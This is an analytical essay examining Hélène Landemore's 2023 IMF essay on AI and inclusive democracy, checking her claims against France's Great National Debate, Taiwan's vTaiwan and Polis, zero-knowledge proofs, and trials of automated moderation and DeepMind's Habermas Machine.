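# Hélène Landemore's 2023 IMF essay on using AI for a more inclusive democracy

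## What does Landemore's essay argue, and what problem does it try to solve?

Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale University who works on deliberative democracy, the theory that laws are legitimate only if they result from public, inclusive deliberation among free and equal citizens. She sat on the governance committee of the French citizens' convention on the end of life, which met in 2022 and 2023, and advised OpenAI's grant program on public input into AI. In December 2023, the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *Finance & Development* (F&D), published her essay *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*. The opinion piece is under three pages long and condenses an argument she had developed at length in an academic paper the year before.

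Deliberation here means that people exchange reasons and arguments while treating one another as equals. Voting and polling count opinions without requiring anyone to defend them. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021), a guide for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), also distinguishes deliberation from the "opinion giving" common on online platforms and in town halls, where people state a view without first having to learn or listen. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Selection by lot is called sortition and usually has two stages. A public authority invites a very large number of people at random, then draws the members from those who volunteer, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population.

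### The argument

The essay opens with fears that AI will take jobs, widen the gap between rich and poor, and concentrate power in a few technology companies that governments can no longer control. The most extreme is "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, in which companies and governments hand over so many decisions to machines that democracy disappears. Landemore replies that societies can still shape how AI develops, "at least for now", and therefore have a responsibility to do so.

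Landemore argues that experts and regulators cannot shape AI alone, any more than they can manage gene editing or climate change alone. She thinks citizens also need a say, for example on how to handle AI's effects on who gains and loses economically, and that both national and international institutions need to hear them.

Landemore argues that governments have been trying to hear from citizens for 40 years, but the results disappointed when large numbers took part. The discussion was often superficial, and politicians found it easy to ignore because they had too much raw material or were unsure what it meant. She proposes AI as a solution. Her examples are Polis, software that Taiwan has used to map public opinion, a Meta experiment in which a program allotted speaking time among 6,000 users, and machine translation and summaries. She concedes that AI facilitators had not yet done better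 than human ones, but they would be cheaper, since discussion among millions would need an enormous number of moderators.

Finally, Landemore argues that democracies improved in this way would have more legitimacy and knowledge to oversee AI, so AI regulation would probably work better in them. This is her boldest claim and the least supported. She offers no case in which a mass consultation improved the enforcement of any rule, on AI or anything else. Her argument also requires democracies to improve while governments still have the control she says they have "for now".

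Landemore's caveats are data bias, privacy, the potential for surveillance, legal challenges, the digital divide, and the exclusion of illiterate and techno-sceptical people. She argues that many of these problems need political, economic, legal and social solutions before technological ones, but adds that technology can help. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else, could verify participants without collecting data on them. A chatbot could explain policy to people in a style that suits them or turn their speech into writing. She does not list the risk that people in power will fail to act on the results, although she has just described this failure in the older consultations.

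### The conflict between deliberation and mass participation

In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* (2022), Landemore set out the theoretical problem that the essay leaves mostly unstated. Deliberative democrats hold that a law is legitimate only if it comes out of a real exchange of reasons that includes everyone on equal terms. She estimates that this exchange breaks down once a group reaches somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. The group then has to delegate the deliberation to some of its members, usually elected ones, and most citizens have no part in the deliberation that justifies the laws to them.

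Philosophers have answered this in different ways. In 1989, Joshua Cohen described a democracy in which equal citizens justify the terms of their common life through public argument, and that early version did not limit the arguing to representatives. Jürgen Habermas thought this was neither possible nor desirable for a whole society. He divided the public sphere into two tracks. Parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate by strict rules and make the decisions, while the wider public talks freely, with little structure, and supplies the agenda. James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, accepts the trade-off between mass participation and good deliberation, and chooses good deliberation within a small random sample. Cristina Lafont rejects that choice because she thinks democratisation requires mass participation.

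Landemore shares Lafont's goal but finds her remedy elitist. In Lafont's model, citizens take grievances to a supreme court, where a few appointed judges deliberate. Landemore is also dissatisfied with Habermas's unregulated public sphere, because she sees no reason it should produce a fair agenda when money and power already shape it. She wants a third track between Habermas's two, in which large numbers of ordinary citizens deliberate in structured settings and set the agenda for the formal institutions.

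Landemore rejects the researcher Martin Hilbert's 2009 proposal to have an AI read everybody's written opinions and distil a policy platform from them. She grants that this would give a far better picture of what people want than a poll does. But on her theory it cannot make a law legitimate, because nobody in the process gives reasons to anyone else. The same strict standard applies to the tools in her own essay.

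### The Great National Debate

Landemore's main example comes from France, where the Yellow Vest movement began protesting a fuel tax in late 2018. President Emmanuel Macron responded with two months of public consultation, from January to March 2019, on taxation, public services, the ecological transition and democracy. Landemore counts around 10,000 town-hall meetings with about 500,000 attendees, grievance books in more than 16,000 municipalities, 1.9 million contributions to a government website, and 21 randomly selected assemblies with about 1,400 members in total.

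The essay gives the number of participants as 1.5 million, while the working paper puts it at about 1.5% of the population, or 1 million people in a country of 67 million. The larger figure has official backing. In *Restitution du Grand débat national*, the prime minister, Édouard Philippe (2019), spoke of more than a million and a half people. Dobler, in *The 2019 Grand Débat national in France*, a research note by one of the debate's independent observers, reports a government estimate of 1.2 million. Nobody counted attendance at the meetings, and a person who attended one and also filled in the online questionnaire may have been counted twice. Anything from 1.5% to a little over 2% of the population is defensible, and Landemore's argument does not depend on the exact figure.

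More importantly, the consultation mostly missed the Yellow Vests, whose revolt had prompted it. The observers handed out questionnaires at local meetings, and Dobler reports that the average participant was 57 years old, 49% were retired, 62% had a higher-education degree and three quarters owned their homes. The Yellow Vests were a decade younger and more likely to be women, to be working and to rent their homes. Meetings were also more common where President Macron was popular. Debates were held in 22% of the municipalities that gave him more than 30% of the first-round vote in 2017, compared with only 1.2% of those that gave him less than 12%.

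Most participants did not deliberate either. The website offered mainly closed questionnaires and no way to reply to anyone. At a typical meeting, the organiser had people take turns speaking for about two hours, and Landemore saw the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race emerge with no facilitator to counter them. The website's limits were the organisers' choice. The Yellow Vests' rival "True Debate" used software from the same French company but let users post arguments and vote, and the official guarantors of the government's debate had suggested a comment function that the organisers never added.

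The results were hard to use because nobody had worked out how to combine evidence as different as self-selected meetings, randomly selected assemblies, grievance books and online comments. Landemore could find no meaningful way to add them up. The organisers showed the regional assemblies an hour of slides on the provisional results, but this had no clear effect on what the members then discussed.

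The essay overstates when it describes past consultations as mostly "low-tech, analog processes, involving no AI whatsoever". The polling firm OpinionWay and its partner Qwam used text-analysis software on the answers to the website's 78 open questions. The government, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, insisted that this was human intelligence with computer assistance, while the think tank Institut Montaigne called it AI. The computer scientists Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021) also called it AI in *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations*. They tried to match the official results with several methods of their own, and none came close. Even different settings of the same algorithm sorted the answers differently. Checking by hand, they found that the official summary had undercounted some categories and omitted others that were larger than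 some it listed. The opacity of the software analysis gave people a new reason to distrust the outcome.

I would be a mistake, in any case, to put the neglect of the results down to data alone, as the essay largely does.

 

Dobler's account suggests the causes were political. The government never said what it would do with the results, and it chose not to rely on the independent commission for public debate. Courant (2019), in *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National*, argued that leaving the contributions unranked hid the most popular proposals and let the government keep control of what emerged. If Courant is right, the confusion benefited the government, and better software would have changed little.

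Landemore credits the debate with some policy changes and with the citizens' convention on climate that followed it, whereas Dobler saw no political outcome at the time of writing. The grievance books went into departmental archives and stayed there. In March 2025 the Assemblée nationale voted unanimously to open them to the public, and the French government promises in *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand Débat national* (2026) to put them online by 2027. According to Jacquot's *Grand débat, conventions, enquêtes* (2026), the national audit court was still calling in September 2026 for someone to use the debate's material.

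### The essay's other precedents

Landemore credits a 2020 OECD report with finding "close to 600" cases in which a random sample of citizens studied an issue and made recommendations. That report, *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, draws on 289. The larger number seems to come from an update, since Chwalisz gives 574 cases in 2021. The mistake may have started with an OECD leaflet, which describes the "almost 600 examples" in the 2021 database as featured in the 2020 report. It doesn't weaken the argument, because the trend is real, and the OECD database now holds 733 cases from 1979 to 2023.

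Her figures for the Conference on the Future of Europe, a year-long EU consultation that ended in May 2022, are more accurate. She reports 5 million visitors to the website and 700,000 people who engaged in debate. The conference's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022) lists close to 5 million unique visitors, 52,346 participants on the platform and 652,532 at events, or about 705,000 participants if nobody did both. But "debate" is too strong a word for much of this activity. Roughly one visitor in a hundred participated actively on the platform, and its 17,671 ideas drew 21,877 comments, just over one each. The sustained deliberation took place in four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens each.

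The phrase "no AI whatsoever" is wrong here. Machine translation made every contribution available in 24 languages, and European Commission researchers built an automated text-analysis tool to help human analysts sort the material. Landemore's own working paper lists translation among the tasks that define AI.

### Two models of mass deliberation

Landemore does not expect a whole country to deliberate together at once. The working paper gives up that ideal and considers two approximations.

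Mass online deliberation is an idea from Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of volunteers share one virtual room, where they post proposals, comment, argue and rate. An algorithm groups similar proposals to give each participant an overview, and assigns moderating and rating to randomly chosen participants. Landemore would have AI do the moderating, grouping, editing and translating, so that people only judge the proposals.

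Landemore has serious doubts about the design. Only the rating step has been tested, in a Finnish consultation on off-road traffic law, and nobody knows whether the design can handle millions of people. Participants would see only a summary of the conversation. With so many people involved, each would have little reason to make an effort. Many might just scroll and tinker with wording, while people with minority views kept quiet. Participants would be volunteers, so they would probably not be representative of the country, which was also the problem with the French meetings.

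Landemore therefore turns to a second model, which multiplies the randomly selected French assemblies. A population of 67 million would form 670,000 assemblies of 100 people. The organisers would reshuffle the members at random after each round until everyone had talked to everyone else. Landemore calls this too time-consuming. Each person would meet at most 99 others per round, so meeting the whole country would take about 677,000 rounds. If each round lasted a day and a half, like the French regional assemblies, the process would take about 2,800 years.

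Landemore therefore looks for a minimum participation rate. She reasons that people tend to accept a referendum when at least half the electorate votes, and that deliberation demands more of them than voting, so the minimum should lie somewhere between the 1.5% of the French debate and 50%. She can see a case for 10 to 15%, but admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary. In France, that would still mean 6.7 to 10 million people. The 716 deliberative processes that the OECD has tracked in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023 involved a little more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens in total, about one-eightieth of the lower figure.

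Landemore also suggests stopping once the assemblies have aired a wide enough range of views. AI could track the conversations and measure when people begin to repeat one another. This may lead to a very different stopping point from the first criterion. If 300 assemblies exhaust the arguments on a question, the organisers could stop after hearing from 30,000 people, less than 0.05% of the population, and legitimacy would again rest on a small sample, much as it does for Fishkin. She replies to a similar objection that a single national assembly leaves millions watching from outside, while a rotation can always take in more people.

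The model has other weaknesses. Nobody has a right to a seat in an assembly chosen by lot in the way that they have a right to vote, so Landemore has to base the model's legitimacy on everyone's being in the pool. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues that even the same group would reach different conclusions if a different person spoke first. Landemore concedes that nobody has properly tested whether parallel assemblies agree. Her best evidence is that 12 of 18 French regional assemblies, each drawn from a different region, called for a new form of democratic governance for the green transition. The model also needs compulsory or well-rewarded attendance to keep the samples representative. Dobler reports that the participation rate in the French draw was 0.49%, which allows self-selection.

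*AI-enabled deliberative democracy*, a 2022 post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, mocked AI's role in these plans as "essentially magic", on the grounds that AI has no well-defined function, so one can assume it will do whatever humans do, cheaply and without bias. Landemore's academic writing is more guarded than that suggests. In the working paper, she calls both models "incredibly demanding, time-consuming, and presumably costly". In the version published as a book chapter in 2024, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, she answers the title question with "a qualified yes". In the magazine essay, she tells readers that they now have the chance to improve such processes "exponentially", and she mentions neither model.

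## How does Taiwan's online consultation work, who takes part, and can their privacy be protected?

Taiwan is Landemore's main example of what technology can add to public consultation. In 2014, protesters from the Sunflower Movement occupied the parliament over a trade bill with mainland China. According to Democracy Technologies, a government minister then asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to design a neutral platform for discussing proposed laws. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combines online consultation with meetings. Its main tool is Polis, open-source software that a team in Seattle had been developing since 2012.

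### How Polis works

The organiser of a Polis conversation sets a topic and writes opening statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. In about half the conversations, the organiser had to approve new statements before they appeared.

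Polis has no reply button. Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, says this keeps trolls out because nobody can attack another person's statement. It also prevents users from arguing with each other. Landemore writes in F&D that people use Polis to express "elaborate opinions", but the 140-character limit makes this hard. If deliberation means exchanging reasons, voting on Polis at best prepares people for it.

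The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then applies principal component analysis, which reduces the columns to the two dimensions that best capture how voters differ. Each participant becomes a point on a map, and a clustering algorithm sorts nearby points into two to five opinion groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that principal component analysis is not meant for binary data such as these votes.

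The software does not interpret the wording of statements at any point. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), a group of Polis developers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic, write in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that Polis had so far used no language processing. Landemore is slightly wrong to say that Polis had begun to integrate machine learning "over the past few months", because its mapping and clustering are machine learning and Polis had long relied on them. The new element in 2023 was the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and converse.

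Polis also ranks statements by their support across the opinion groups. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, documents the method. For each group, the software computes (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), which estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from producing extreme values. The software then multiplies the estimates for all the groups.

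Suppose there is one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 77% | 91/102 × 3/22 ≈ 0.12 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement A has the larger majority, but B ranks far higher because both groups support it. This gives even a small group something close to a veto, which the developers intended as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority".

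The ranking depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had split the same 120 people into two groups of 60, each with half of the original smaller group, A would score 0.57 and B 0.48. Clustering should prevent such a poor split, but its results are not very stable. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number in 42 of them. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result.

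Tang says that on Polis "overlap goes viral", because a statement spreads only if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. That describes how Polis ranks statements, but it uses a different formula to choose which one to show next. According to Gelauff, this formula favours statements that are new, that few people skip, that many people agree with overall, or that separate the groups. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. Before 2018, Polis gave every statement the same weight, so the formula played no part in vTaiwan's most famous case.

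### The Uber consultation

In 2015, vTaiwan held a consultation on UberX, a service in which drivers without a professional licence carried paying passengers. The organisers contacted taxi companies, unions and Uber drivers. Tang recalls that the online stage was meant to last three weeks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* reports that more than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements and formed two groups, one for Uber and one against.

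The statements that won broad support included calls for a fair regulatory regime and for the registration of private passenger vehicles. The interested parties then met in public for two hours to refine the results. Polis helped set the agenda for this meeting, but people could answer one another's arguments only once they met. The government then wrote new rules that drew on the consensus that Uber and taxi firms should compete on equal terms.

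Later accounts tend to inflate vTaiwan's record. According to the project's website, as cited by Democracy Technologies, vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues by 2018, and 80% of them (about 21) had led to decisive government action. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025) credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, which may be the same 26 issues. The government could refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and one policymaker called the process "a tiger without teeth".

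### Did 12 million people take part?

Landemore writes that "this tool" engages 12 million people, "or nearly half the population". If so, Taiwan would already be far above the 10 to 15% participation that she considers a plausible minimum for mass deliberation. But the figure very probably comes from Join, the government's participation website, which people use mainly for petitions. Tang has said that more than half of Taiwan's 23 million citizens have visited Join. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* also says that more than half the population has interacted with Join, and gives vTaiwan's size as "200,000+".

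The number of visitors is a poor measure of participation. Websites usually recognise devices or browsers, so they may count a person with a phone and a laptop twice, and a family that shares a computer once. Someone who glanced at one page counts as much as someone who wrote a petition. A petition needs 5,000 supporters to get a reasoned reply from the government, and Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that only 289 of 13,853 proposals had reached that number by June 2022. Two well-known petitions, for and against moving Taiwan to Japan's time zone, drew about 8,000 signatures each, according to Tang. Visitors can comment on petitions, but Bertelsmann Stiftung found little in-depth interaction.

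The number of people who have taken part in vTaiwan is also uncertain. Tang has put the total at "maybe a few hundred thousand people", and Yang and Bachmann give more than 200,000. But Democracy Technologies describes 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020, which may include people who never voted and omit some who did.

Other Polis conversations suggest what level of participation is realistic. The largest that Gelauff studied, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, had about 33,500 participants. In the same year, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in one. Small and colleagues call this 3% remarkably high and say 0.1 to 0.3% would be typical for such a town. The Uber consultation reached about 0.02% of Taiwan's population.

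### Can participants talk to an opinion group?

Landemore also says that Polis users "can now engage with" an LLM that represents each opinion group and explains its position. She seems to be describing a trial of Talk to the City, a separate program developed by the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs tried the program under the name "Polis 2.0" at an AI event in July 2023.

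nishio, in *Hatsu Searches Polis 2.0*, provides a rough machine translation of an account from the following month. The organisers imported statements and votes from Polis into Talk to the City, which sorted them into new groups. Users could then chat with an LLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo, that played the part of a group. When the writer rejected one group's objection to AI tools in what seem to be legal assessments, the LLM acknowledged the disagreement. It then argued that such tools could introduce bias and that these judgements need a human grasp of context.

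In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a ministry transcript, Deger Turan of the institute and Tang discuss a demonstration in which the software gave an LLM all of a group's data and let it continue from there. Turan asked whether the AI would represent the community accurately and answered, "Probably not." Turan thought the software was more useful to researchers who wanted to find out where two groups disagreed. In May 2024, five months after Landemore's essay, AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) still called Talk to the City an "alpha-stage tool". The institute listed a report and a data file as the tool's outputs and acknowledged that the process lacked dialogue among participants.

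Landemore thinks these conversations make Polis "more truly deliberative". They may well help people understand a view they dislike, which an anonymous vote cannot do. But the people whose view the LLM presents never hear the reply, so they cannot answer it or change their minds because of it. Landemore objects to Martin Hilbert's AI-written policy platform because nobody in the process gives reasons to anyone else, and the same objection applies here. She partly recognises this later in the essay, where she contrasts deliberation among humans with deliberation between humans and "LLM impersonators".

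By 2025, vTaiwan had no direct government support and was run by five to seven active volunteers, with about 50 participants per event, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. Its use of AI was modest. The volunteers used LLMs to summarise opinions, compare opinion groups and draft reports. Participants did not use the AI tools directly, but they voted on whether the summaries were accurate.

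That check matters because AI rewording can confuse readers. Before an event on fraud, the team had an AI system remove offensive or emotional wording from people's statements. In one statement, it replaced 車手, which can mean an ordinary driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang, with a phrase meaning roughly "basic labour of the fraud gangsters", which confused local readers. The volunteers also found that AI tools were less reliable in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and blamed a lack of good training data.

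### Does Polis reduce polarisation?

Landemore says that Polis "reduces polarization" by helping people understand one another. The Uber case shows that Polis can find points on which opposing camps agree, which is valuable to a government looking for a workable rule. The case doesn't show that either camp changed its view of the other. To establish that, researchers would have to measure people's attitudes before and after they used Polis and compare them with those of similar people who didn't use it, and Landemore cites no study that does this.

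People also agree more easily on vague statements. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), a pilot with vTaiwan and other groups, asked an international group about priorities for governing AI, and 307 of 389 statements won at least 70% agreement. Only 2 of 51 statements reached that level when a youth group considered how AI should handle regional and cultural differences. The comparison is rough because the groups were different. Still, few people in the Uber dispute would have opposed a "fair regulatory regime", but deciding what counted as fair was difficult.

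Yang and Bachmann tracked changes of opinion at a vTaiwan event on AI regulation in December 2024, but these occurred during face-to-face discussion, so they can't be attributed to Polis. Tang points to a rise in trust in Taiwan's government from 9% in 2014 to over 70% during the following decade. However, trust in government is not the same as polarisation, and Bertelsmann Stiftung thinks that Taiwan's pandemic policies also strengthened trust. A few consultations with several thousand participants each are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

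The opinion map is poor evidence on this question as well. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups without testing whether a single group would fit better, so it tends to show separate groups even where opinion is not really divided.

### Who gets left out?

The people who choose to take part in vTaiwan are not typical of the country. People Powered reports that most are between 20 and 40, with higher education and good digital skills. The organisers let people in other cities join online, but this doesn't help those who avoid computers or struggle to read. Join seems to reach a wider range of people, though it is the least deliberative of Taiwan's platforms. Tang says that its most active users are around 15 and around 65, with no obvious gap between men and women or between town and country.

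In 2024, the government used a different method to consult the public about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what Taiwan should do. Tang says that thousands of people volunteered and that the organisers chose a group that statistically resembled the population. The 447 members met online in about 45 rooms of ten. AI helped run the discussions and combine ideas. Members had to persuade the others in their room before an idea could go forward.

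The assembly comes much closer to Landemore's ideal than Polis does, because people had to give reasons to others who might disagree. Sortition also corrected for some of the differences between volunteers and everyone else, but not all of them, since most people who received the message never volunteered and anyone without a phone could not be invited. The assembly also gave up mass participation, with roughly one member for every 50,000 people in Taiwan.

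vTaiwan offers a little evidence for Landemore's hope that AI could help excluded people take part. One participant said that the AI had helped her organise fragmented thoughts. But someone who can't read the AI's version would need to hear it read back, or have a human helper, to catch an error like the one with 車手.

### Can zero-knowledge proofs protect participants?

Organizers of a consultation have to check that participants are eligible and that nobody votes twice. Recording names lets them do this, but it also creates a file of who holds which opinions. Landemore proposes zero-knowledge proofs, with which people could show they are eligible without saying who they are.

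In a common design, each person's phone creates a secret number and computes from it a code that nobody can turn back into the number. An authority checks the person's identity once and adds the code to a public list of eligible people. When the person votes, their phone proves that it holds the secret number for one of the codes on the list, without revealing which one.

The phone also sends a second code, computed from the same secret and the name of the consultation. If the person tries to vote again, the phone produces the same second code and the organisers reject the vote. They cannot trace this code back to the list. Each consultation has a different name and therefore produces a different code, so nobody can link a person's votes across consultations. The public still has to trust the authority not to add invented people to the list, and a participant can still sell or lend the secret.

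Landemore's two examples, text-message authentication and blockchain, are not in themselves zero-knowledge proofs. To send someone a login code, an organiser needs their phone number, which is the kind of personal data she hopes to avoid collecting. The code also proves only that the person has access to that phone. A blockchain is a record that many computers share so that nobody can easily alter it. It could store the list of eligible people and the codes already used, but it doesn't hide anything on its own, and many blockchains are public.

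Even a perfect proof of eligibility protects people's identities only when they enter the consultation, and what they write afterward may still identify them. Landemore suggests that whistleblowers could use zero-knowledge proofs, but if only three people at a company know a fact, anyone investigating the leak has only three suspects.

Votes on Polis can add to the privacy problem. Organisers can publish downloadable data that replaces each participant's name with a number, and Gelauff used these files to reconstruct the voting histories of people who had written statements. If a taxi driver described an incident that a colleague recognised, the colleague could find the driver's number in the file and look up every other vote the driver cast.

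Organisers could prevent this by giving each participant a new, unlinkable code for every statement. But Polis has to link each person's votes to group people who vote alike, so the opinion map would then need more elaborate cryptography to work. Organisers could more easily publish only vote totals, though outsiders could not then check the groups as Gelauff did. Anonymity was even harder in the 2024 assembly, because the members of each room could see one another.

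## Can AI lead, translate and summarise public discussions as well as people?

In her 2023 essay, Landemore accepted that nobody had shown AI facilitators to be better than human ones, and argued for them mainly because they would cost less. The only automated facilitator she described was a Stanford University program that Meta had used for its 2022 discussion among users in 32 countries. Researchers have since compared that program with human moderators in randomised trials.

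### Running a discussion

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), by Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, three of the platform's developers, explains how it works. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, in video rooms that ideally hold 8 to 15 people. Microphones stay muted until someone clicks a button to speak. That person gets 45 seconds, and anyone else who clicks joins a queue that the whole room can see. The software prompts everyone if nobody speaks for 20 seconds, and privately prompts anyone who stays silent for about three minutes.

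The organisers vet arguments for and against each proposal in advance, and the screen shows them to the group. Any participant can call a private vote on moving to the next item, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree. Reminders appear when time is nearly up. If the group runs 20% over time, the software moves it on anyway.

Very little of this requires AI, since most of it relies on timers and vote counts. AI transcribes the speech, flags possible abuse to human supervisors, and tracks which of the listed arguments the group has neglected so that a prompt can mention one.

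The most informative comparison took place in Finland in November 2023, a month before Landemore's essay came out. The organisers invited 30,000 randomly selected people to discuss two citizens' initiatives on drugs and two on fuel taxes, and 671 took part. A lottery assigned 237 of them to the Stanford platform, 234 to Zoom calls and 200 to a Helsinki hotel, the last two groups with human moderators. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that people in all three settings learned about the issues, became less polarised and changed their opinions in the same direction. The size of the changes differed only slightly. Gelauff and colleagues say that a later randomised trial in Nepal, which used audio without video, mostly supported these findings.

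Participants liked the automated version less. On the Stanford platform, 83% were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% on Zoom and 95% in person (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, the organisers' Finnish-language report). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial can't show what caused it, because the Zoom groups had different software as well as a human moderator. People may have missed the moderator, or disliked the muted microphones and 45-second turns.

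The human moderators in this trial also had a narrow job. Both events used the format of Fishkin's deliberative poll, in which moderators stay neutral, don't correct false statements and don't seek consensus. Software can do much of this job by keeping time and inviting quiet people to speak. Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on recommendations, so their facilitator may need to notice that two people are arguing about different things, or work out why someone has stopped talking. The Finnish trial didn't test whether software can do this.

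In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, Kaisa Herne, who co-led the trial, told Lovio that automated moderation is considerably less expensive than human moderation. Landemore's lower threshold for mass deliberation is 10% of the French population, which is 6.7 million people, or 670,000 groups of ten. If each group met for six hours, about as long as the Finnish groups, human moderators would have to work roughly 4 million hours, which would cost €200 million at €50 an hour. But paying each participant the €200 that the Finns received would cost over €1.3 billion, with or without human moderators. The stronger argument for software is that no country could easily find and train 670,000 moderators for the same weekend.

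*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised experiments with a more active kind of facilitator. The participants, 1,786 in one experiment and 2,611 in the other, held ten-minute discussions in groups of four or five. In some groups, a bot introduced an argument with the words "Have you considered" and a short explanation. The researchers presented the bot as an ordinary participant, a moderator or an AI. It widened the range of arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiments don't show whether an AI would produce a fair selection of arguments on its own.

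### Writing a statement that a group can accept

Some facilitators also help a group find out what it agrees on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an LLM system to do this, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain the procedure in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM uses these opinions to draft a set of, say, 32 possible group statements. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election.

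The members see the leading drafts and rank them themselves. They write critiques of the winner, which the system uses to produce new drafts in the same way. After another vote, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. If a majority prefers one draft to each of the others, that draft wins. The method doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If three members slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while the other two can accept B but find A unacceptable, A still beats B. Polis would probably favour B if it had put the two objectors in their own opinion group. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight, and tests of an earlier version of the system included a rule that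 considered only the most dissatisfied member. Whoever sets up the software therefore makes a political choice when picking the rule, and participants may never notice it.

The original experiment, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together. The groups had at most five members, few enough for a human mediator to handle, but the human mediators took several minutes to write a statement, while the AI took seconds.

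By January 2026, Tessler and colleagues were asking whether such a system could ease Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of combining mass participation, real deliberation and political equality. They are optimistic about participation because the amount of text the best LLMs can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so it is becoming feasible for them to read thousands of opinions. But they worry that a statement meant to please thousands of people would be bland, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected 1,000 real opinions or included invented ones.

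They propose solving this in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and finally merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect all 111 statements. The team has not tested this method, and it has an obvious weakness. If one person at every table held the same unusual opinion, 100 people would share it, but the system might leave it out of every table's statement as the view of a single person.

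The team warns that the system may treat people unequally, because it may misjudge those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, while others may learn to misstate their opinions to get a better result. The system also combines opinions without assessing whether they are well informed, so good deliberation would require giving participants expert evidence or help with checking facts. The team doesn't know whether people would act in good faith if a real political decision were at stake.

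### Is this still deliberation?

The Habermas Machine only partly avoids Landemore's objection to Martin Hilbert's AI-written policy platform, because the members of a group never talk to one another. They can criticise a draft and see it change. But someone who writes that a draft ignores rural voters gets back a new draft, not a reply from anyone who disagrees, and may never learn why the rest of the group preferred different wording.

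Tessler and colleagues accept that people who don't meet lose chances to build trust and empathy, but they say that writing in private frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. They also point out that a decision may affect far more people than could fit in the room, and that those left out lose something too.

The second reply is a good reason to collect opinions this way, but it doesn't turn the result into deliberation. By Landemore's standard, the Habermas Machine is most useful for preparing a text that people then discuss. Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which a human facilitator edits the AI's draft before sharing it with the group. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes an online discussion in which participants vote on AI-written consensus statements. The objection largely doesn't apply to the Stanford moderator, because participants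 speak to each other and the software mostly manages their turns.

### Is AI "50 percent more accurate" at summaries?

Landemore writes in F&D that, according to recent research, AI is "50 percent more accurate than human beings" at summarising. She doesn't name the study and says only that trained undergraduates compared AI summaries of deliberation transcripts with summaries by human coders.

The figure is hard to interpret. If accuracy means the share of a summary that is correct, the human coders can't have scored above 67%, because a score 50% higher would then exceed 100%. They would have got at least a third of the content wrong, which is a low standard for AI to beat. If the figure instead compares how often the students judged each summary to be better, a 60 to 40 split would produce it.

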